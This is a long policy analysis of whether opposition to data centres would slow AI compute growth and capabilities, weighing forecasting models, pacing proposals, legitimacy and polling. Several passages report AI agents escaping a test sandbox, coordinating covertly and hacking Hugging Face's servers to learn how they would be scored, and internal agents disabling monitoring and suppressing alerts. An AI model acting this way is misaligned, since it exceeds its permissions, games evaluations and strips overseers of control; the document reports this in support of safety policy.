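Even a permanent ban on new data-centre power would not stop compute from growing. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter from May 2026, reports that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of 2024 and 2025 while its compute roughly quadrupled, so compute per watt rose by about a third each year. At that rate, a company that could add no power but replaced all its chips each year would still double its compute in about two and a half years. That growth would be very slow by the industry's standards, and replacing the chips would be very expensive.

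The cost of compute may slow its growth before public opposition does. Spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to the same newsletter, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute, total spending would have to more than double each year for them to keep quadrupling their own compute annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

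If money were short, losing some sites to opposition would cause no delay, because money, not sites, would limit the build-out. But any compute that opponents did remove would take longer to replace, because capacity would be growing more slowly. Losing a tenth of all compute causes a delay of 1.4 months when capacity doubles every nine months, and 2.7 months when it doubles every eighteen.

### How compute growth affects what AI can do

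*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay advances in AI abilities. It measures ability by "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can finish, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The research organisation METR found that the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

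Whitfill and colleagues begin with two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms act like extra compute, so doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding experiments helps, and β (beta) sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if E keeps growing. Within months, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

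If companies divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that can happen only if γ is constant. The time horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

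The steady growth of both is weak evidence by itself, since AI companies' staff and spending also grew over those years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one part of the model separately. They used two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used much the same algorithms to train models of different sizes within each family. If γ is constant, each doubling of training compute should raise the time horizon by the same percentage in both families.

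A single slope fit all 30 data points fairly well, explaining about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and between benchmarks. Correcting for models whose size did not suit the amount of text they learned from raised this to 95%. The estimated slope was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute made the time horizon nearly three times as long.

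The test has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covers only two model families, the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The test supports a stable link between training compute and ability when algorithms stay the same, but it can't confirm the second equation, in which compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve.

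### Seven years late

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, a technology news site. In that projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028, then more slowly. With this slowdown, the model predicts that AI able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033, rather than 2029 as the past trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

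The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches that standard later, so more of the remaining progress has to happen during the period of slow growth. If larger models also bring diminishing returns, as the levelling off may indicate, the delays increase further, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. Counting human researchers as well as compute makes little difference, because halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

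This forecast is about a company that expects to slow its spending and doesn't consider opponents of data centres, but the model can also be used to estimate their effect. If opponents caused a one-off loss that put compute four months behind, the time horizon would eventually fall about four months behind too. To cause a delay of several years, they would have to keep compute growth down for many years.

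The forecast also assumes that compute is the only limit on better algorithms, so more researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues themselves call this assumption contestable. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. They say the model applies only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

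Progress in the following year was faster than a simple link to the world's compute would suggest. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI ability, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses an OpenAI graph that also shows a sharp acceleration in how well the company's models learn to predict text during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The growth of new computing capacity did not speed up over the same period.

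This is only weak evidence against Whitfill and colleagues. The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models grows fivefold each year. The index also measures something different from time horizon. The slowdown in OpenAI's projection does not start until about 2028, so events in 2026 can't show whether AI would slow down with it.

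### Better algorithms without new buildings

Companies can improve their models without building anything. From their slope and the record of recent models, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make each unit of training compute about 3.5 times as effective every year, but their range runs from about two to 37 times.

If better algorithms multiply a company's effective compute by 3.5 a year, and its training compute grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's figure, then its effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year, doubling every 2.9 months. A company that lost a quarter of its training compute, but whose algorithms kept improving as before, would make up the loss in about five weeks. If its training compute stopped growing, it would still progress at about 44% of its old speed.

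That second figure is probably too optimistic beyond the short term. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that test new algorithms, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress gradually fades if experimental compute stops growing. Opponents of this view could answer it by showing that researchers can learn much more from each experiment.

AI may help them do that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month. Spending is an input, so this doesn't prove that research is speeding up at a similar rate. But companies seem to find the agents useful enough to keep giving researchers more of them.

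How far AI can take over research makes a bigger difference to forecasts than any plausible loss of data centres. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to predict when AI will outperform top experts in almost every field. The adapted model gives June 2027 if AI gets better at recognising valuable research results as quickly as it improves at other research skills, and February 2029 if it improves at this much more slowly. Compute grows at the same rate in both versions. The 20-month difference is five times the delay to American compute from losing 45% of the additions planned for 2028.

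If the earlier date is right, most of the opposition would also come too late to affect when advanced AI arrives. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for this milestone is July 2027, when almost none of the data centres that states might now block would have opened. If advanced AI doesn't arrive until the 2030s, as in Whitfill and colleagues' slower forecast, opponents would have many more years to affect it.

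There is a strong case that data centres would remain important if AI research were automated, because the AI systems doing the research would run on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that as AI improves, more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. A company that lost compute would then lose some of its researchers as well as some of its capacity for experiments. Automation could therefore make compute more valuable to research. It could still shorten the delay caused by losing compute, because everything else would be improving much faster.

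### Why a six-week delay might cost only two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve safety. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

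The figure is so small because Anthropic keeps all its chips, and its staff can keep running experiments and improving the methods for the next model while the training run is delayed. When the run starts, it can use what they have learned, so the model should be better than one trained six weeks earlier, and that improvement recovers most of the lost time.

Measures that slow research directly delay advanced AI more in the same model. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence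 by about four months, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out, by 37 days. The delays are longer than the wait itself because the wait applies to each new model in turn. They are still fairly short because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Taking compute away from research would have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company without a limit uses 64% of its compute for this research. If real companies are similar, the limit would cut the compute they use for this research by about three-quarters.

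The harsher of the two Texas pauses would reduce American compute by about 11% at the end of 2028, and companies could choose to take none of that cut from research. But two or three days is not a good estimate for the effect of a blocked data centre, because Anthropic keeps all its chips during its delay, while a company whose data centre never opens has fewer chips for both experiments and training.

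All these estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, or closely based on them. The group wants AI development to slow far more than any company has offered, so it has an interest in showing that modest measures achieve little. Its models also assume that AI will soon automate much of AI research, which makes most kinds of delay look short. Someone who doubts that assumption should expect lost compute to cause a longer delay.

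### Which slows first, training or everyday use?

In 2026 demand for AI grew faster than companies could add compute, so they had to choose between training their next models and serving their customers. That shortage is the best available guide to what they would do if local opposition made compute scarcer, although opposition did little to cause it.

AI companies responded to the compute shortage by rationing customers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic's subscribers began to use up their limits faster at busy times, and that the company stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic had also lowered a default setting for its coding assistant's thinking. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million. The compute used to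 train the most advanced models still kept growing about fivefold a year.

By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had also risen by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year. The estimate of demand is rough, because it combines figures such as the number of tokens Google processes with guesses about how much software engineers would use. Some of the growth in demand also comes from small models that need little compute.

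A shortage of computing power would affect some uses much more than others. By the same estimate, the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second when answering short requests to a large model. For very long requests, such as an agent working through a large body of code, they could produce only 500 million. A shortage would therefore restrict agents that do long tasks before it restricted ordinary chatbots. Those agents are the kind of AI most likely to change how companies operate.

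Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and many everyday users to move to smaller ones. These users would not necessarily get worse AI than they have now, because smaller models improve quickly. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. The capacity of hardware to run AI is also growing faster than its raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its compute grew 2.6 times.

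Opposition would probably slow the spread of advanced AI before it slowed its invention. A laboratory might still build, on schedule, a model that could do most office work, but have too few chips to run it for every company that wanted it. The economy would then change more slowly.

### How long companies could protect their research

The leading AI companies can also get compute from other firms. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20%. The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers and uses such as ranking social media posts. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's spending on compute has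 quadrupled each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

If opponents reduced the total supply, companies growing this fast could outbid others for what remained, though not indefinitely, and the shortage would fall mostly on firms with less money. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry added compute.

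A company could also move compute from serving customers to research, but that compute would run out sooner. In Larsen and Dean's example, serving customers uses 19% of a company's compute. Moving all of it to research would let the company absorb a one-off loss of 19%, equal to 2.7 months of growth if compute doubles every nine months. If compute instead doubled every twelve months, the company would fall 19% behind its old trend in about 11 months, and research would then have to slow as well.

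Companies would not go that far willingly, because they need their customers' money to pay for research. They would be more likely to keep serving their most profitable customers, go ahead with their next training run, and make other users wait.

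## Would a slowdown driven by public opposition make AI safer?

A shortage of compute would probably affect AI companies' customers before their researchers, so opposition to data centres may barely slow the work that safety experts worry about most. Opposition could still make AI safer if people used the extra time well, or if politicians granted permits in exchange for safety rules, but it could also make AI more dangerous, for instance by pushing data centres into countries with weaker oversight.

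Safety experts fear that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

### Time, bargaining power and precedent

The basic argument for any slowdown is that safety work takes time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues that if a new level of AI arrives before anyone knows how to build it safely, the results could be fatal for humanity. AI systems could do most of the safety research, but they would need time too.

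Lawmakers also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) describes them as slow, and that June he worried that even the newest government measures were at least a year behind the technology. Senator Sanders similarly defends the federal bill to halt data centres by saying that "a moratorium will give us time" (quoted in The Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum*).

Delay also gives governments bargaining power. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a national halt until the public has adequate protection. By the Carnegie model's estimate, a six-month delay would cost the owners of the 18 gigawatts of data centre capacity due in Texas in 2028 about $64 billion, so a governor could ask for a great deal in return for permits. A state could require developers to disclose whether a site will train frontier models (the most advanced ones)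 and to show that they can shut the site down in an emergency. But the laws Hinojosa wants in Texas concern labour, secrecy, subsidies, utility bills and local control, and none covers what the AI does.

The third possible benefit is a precedent for public control. Politicians have now seen that opposing the industry can be popular. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, notes that Kelly Ayotte, New Hampshire's governor, took up the call for a moratorium and won re-election. He also quotes Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI development at the top of her party's agenda. Legislators who have voted to block a data center may find it easier to vote to halt development of an AI model.

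### Buildings instead of capabilities

A halt to new data centres applies equally to sites for training the most capable AI model and sites for storing photographs, and it leaves existing data centres running. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, neither of which depended on a new data centre. The first is that AI had been helping to build its own successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is that in July, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

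Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal and runs a non-profit that warns about its risks, agrees that a moratorium on data centres "isn't enough". He and a team of researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Nobody could then use a stolen or smuggled chip to develop a more advanced model. The team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

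Even the remaining 0.1% might matter eventually. Carlsmith warns that any compute that escapes control becomes more powerful as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate they have, the hidden chips would be able to do as much in about five and a half years as today's entire stock can do now. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, though, with so few chips for experiments.

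The building moratoriums that opponents of data centres seek are a crude limit on dangerous AI, but they are easy to enforce because a county official can see whether a company is building. Inspectors cannot easily tell whether a researcher has thought of a better algorithm. Carlsmith similarly argues that compute gives governments leverage because it comes from a very specific supply chain.

### Weaker oversight elsewhere

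Blocked projects can move to places with fewer rules. AI Now cites one that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. A project that goes abroad may end up under a government that could seize the chips or copy the models. Carlsmith worries about restraint that benefits authoritarian states.

Moving a data centre does not necessarily weaken oversight of AI models, because American counties never oversaw the models. A law on how OpenAI tests its models could apply wherever OpenAI rents its computers. Relocation is therefore a minor concern when a project moves between two American states. It is a much greater concern when a large foreign campus holds a company's best models, though the United States can still refuse to export the chips.

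### Chips waiting to be switched on

Suppose compute normally grows 2.5-fold in a year, but a pause keeps new chips from running for that year while factories keep making them. If the owners switch on all the chips when the pause ends, compute jumps 2.5-fold within weeks. The industry reaches that level about when it would have without a pause, but everyone else loses the chance to adapt gradually. Researchers call this build-up of unused chips an "overhang".

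A pause on construction is unlikely to cause such a jump, because no new data centres would be ready for the chips when it ended. A data centre takes about two years to build, and few companies would buy chips only to store them while they lose value. The risk is greater if a state lets developers finish their buildings but withholds permission to run the turbines, as could have happened at Nexus Hubbard in Texas.

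The jump might also be smaller than it sounds. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 2.5 times as much training compute lets AI finish tasks only about one and a half times as long. But the extra chips could run 2.5 times as many copies of an existing model, which would matter if the danger came from large groups of agents.

### Fewer companies, and models kept in-house

If compute is scarce, the richest companies can outbid the rest. In Epoch AI's example, two companies end up with most of the world's compute. Carlsmith's main concern about international limits on AI is that many versions would concentrate power in this way.

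A government can supervise three companies more easily than 30, and three can more easily agree to slow down. But three very large companies can also put more pressure on the government. Concentrating the industry in a few companies would therefore make AI safer only if strong oversight came first, and a data-centre moratorium doesn't provide that oversight.

A company short of chips might also keep its best model for its own researchers and sell customers a cheaper one. The public would then know less about what AI can do, although the company's own use of the model could still be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not for sale. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI later found that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

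Companies need customers' money, which limits how long they can hold a model back. They also use models internally before release, even when compute is plentiful. A slowdown chosen for safety can also widen the gap between the models a company has and those the public can use, if it delays launches. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has paused some model launches. The remedy in each case is a rule on internal use.

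### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei thinks a slowdown is worthwhile only if researchers have something useful to do with the time. In his September essay, he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

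He proposed three steps that September. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

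In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for a law. In the version Lifland quotes, the law would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The law would also include the 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

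| | Data-centre moratorium | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| **New data centres** | Stops or delays them | Does not address them |
| **Training on existing chips** | Allows it | Requires a risk assessment, and the government could block it |
| **Internal use of a new model** | Allows it | Requires a risk assessment and a wait before some research |
| **Release to the public** | Allows it | Requires outside testing, and the government could block it |
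| **What would justify going ahead** | Usually rules on power, water and siting | Evidence that the model is safe enough |

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this plan voluntarily. According to Lotz, it delayed its next model's pre-training mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, not because of any security incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard than it had yet reached. A reader of that post notes that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers to safety work. This reassignment may help more than the delay, which Lifland estimates gains only two or three days.

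Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time researchers need. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement, so he wants to pause AI research and development before negotiating with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An extra year or two would therefore use up the lead unless China also slowed down, willingly or because it could not get enough chips.

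Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic hopes to lead by example, which works best if it is among the most advanced companies, but that trying to stay in front encourages its rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz nevertheless supports two of Amodei's less noticed positions, that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

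### Who may set the pace?

Even a good plan needs someone with the right to impose it. In Scharpf's terms, a plan could have output legitimacy because it makes AI safer, but lack input legitimacy because the public had no say in it. Speed matters too. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

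Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to the head of an AI company. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and can impose huge fines. Without that government backing, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Many evaluators would also be tempted by much better-paid jobs at the company they were checking.

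Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked in June for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models, and he asked for similar powers again in November. But Congress had not passed such a law by early December, so Karpf's criticism still applied to the evaluators Anthropic had invited in. A company can act within days, faster than any legislature, but it can reverse its decisions just as quickly.

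In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) questions whether anyone consented to AI that can replace human labour. Lovely argues that a legitimate process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI, whereas companies only ask the public how they would adjust it. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide its models, but the company decided how to use their answers. Lovely also points out that Amodei told CBS joint oversight by democratic governments would be "the work of years", yet has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

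This is a strong argument about input legitimacy. Societies seldom vote on a technology before somebody invents it, but few inventors have predicted consequences as large as those Amodei predicts. Lovely's assumption that the public would refuse is weaker, since polls find more Americans in favour of slowing AI than of stopping it.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026, written with Audrey Tang) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, hear evidence and deliberate. Landemore and Tang think the race between companies, and between countries, resembles a "stag hunt", in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag, and leaves only for fear that another will.

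Whether a company should slow down depends on how far it trusts its rivals to do the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company gains 4 if every company slows down, 3 if it races whatever the others do, and 0 if it slows down while somebody else races. It should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all the others will. If its rivals decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to slow down when there are five of them, and about 87% likely when there are two.

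Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and countries need a way to check on each other and a witness they all believe. Evaluators hired by an American company to apply its own standards will not reassure the Chinese government. But the argument holds only if a slowdown is worth more to everyone than winning the race. If a company or government thinks the winner will gain lasting power over the rest, it will race even if it fully trusts its rivals.

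A global assembly could have more input legitimacy than any company or single government, because people from every country would take part. But it would probably be slow, and it would need governments to carry out its decisions. France's 150-member citizens' convention on climate took about nine months in 2019 and 2020, and the government then weakened or dropped many of its proposals.

Elected legislatures already have that authority, and Krueger argues that Congress has a duty to use it. Amodei objects that Congress may take several years to act, during which AI could change beyond recognition. But Congress could pass one law and let an agency make the urgent decisions, as it did for aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash. The same case also supports Karpf, because the agency had earlier let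 Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

The executive branch can act quickly without a new law. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls that June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. An elected administration made these decisions, but the public had little chance to judge the reasons. Amodei's proposed law would require a clear administrative process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary and secretive ones.

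Local votes on data centres have democratic authority over land use. The residents of Piqua, Ohio, were entitled to punish officials who approved a data centre, but nobody had asked them how fast the world should develop AI. An elected legislature that delegates its powers to an independent agency seems the best compromise between legitimacy and speed, provided it passes the law in time.

### Can anger about bills become support for safety rules?

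More people already support AI safety rules than oppose data centres. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% would not. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans agreed.

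The parties differ more on how serious the danger is. 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. But slightly under half of adults see competing with China as a high priority, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

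Krueger says voters want a pause on AI itself, but Quinnipiac found less support for a pause when it also offered a slowdown as a choice. In its poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

This support has not produced a law. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. But supporters of safety standards need Congress to pass a new law, which is harder in American politics than blocking one. They also have no obvious party to turn to, since 39% of adults in Labow's survey trust neither party to handle AI well.

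The break-in at Hugging Face tested whether a frightening event could make up for this. OpenAI announced on 21 July that an agent had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw. The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

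Public opinion moved less than one might expect. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do them more harm than good in daily life, little changed from its March poll. In Labow's survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, below the 71% YouGov found in May, though the two pollsters asked in different ways. But YouGov found concern rising quickly by September, so the incident may have made people who were already uneasy take the danger more seriously.

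Officials and executives reacted more visibly. Amodei published his first essay in September and cited the attack as one of his two reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours, according to Landemore and Tang. The same month, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company's announcement. Boone reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. Bonta describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the case singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues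 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If that is true, it is a better argument for an industry-wide law than for leaving OpenAI alone. The suit relies on existing law, so it did not need a new vote.

Anger about electricity bills could help safety campaigners by giving politicians who already distrust the industry a reason to act. But the alliance between residents and campaigners may not last, because a developer that pays for its own power and gives each household $10,000 might satisfy the neighbours without changing its models. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West stress the need to hold the companies themselves accountable. Safety campaigners who rely on weak claims about water also risk losing credibility when they talk about cyberattacks. Carlsmith warns that badly designed restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

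### How much time a safety planner should count on

Safety planners should assume that opposition to data centres will give them no extra time before 2028. The state pauses of 2026 and 2027 mostly affect data centres due in 2028 or later, while Amodei's warning about groups of agents covers March to September 2027. Any measure to prevent that danger has to work for AI running on the chips companies already have.

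For 2028 and after, a reasonable range for the delay in compute is a few days to about four months, based on the earlier estimates for one-off losses of capacity. The delay could be longer if opposition keeps slowing compute growth for years, but planners should not depend on it. AI itself could be delayed less, because algorithms would keep improving.

Extra months help only if safety researchers can use them. Suppose a dangerous ability is due in 18 months and a compute shortage delays it by six weeks. If safety researchers lose a tenth of their compute throughout, and their output falls in proportion, they will do about 17.6 months' worth of work in 19.5 months, slightly less than the 18 months' worth they would have done without the delay. Many safety projects need little compute, so the real loss would probably be smaller, but planners should still try to get a guaranteed share of compute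 for safety before a shortage begins.

It is hard to predict when a pause will end. Texas's freeze on permits, for example, lasted only eight weeks. A pause is therefore better used for safety projects that produce something useful within a few weeks, such as a new test for deception or a better way to detect agents disabling their monitoring, than for a programme that needs a full year.
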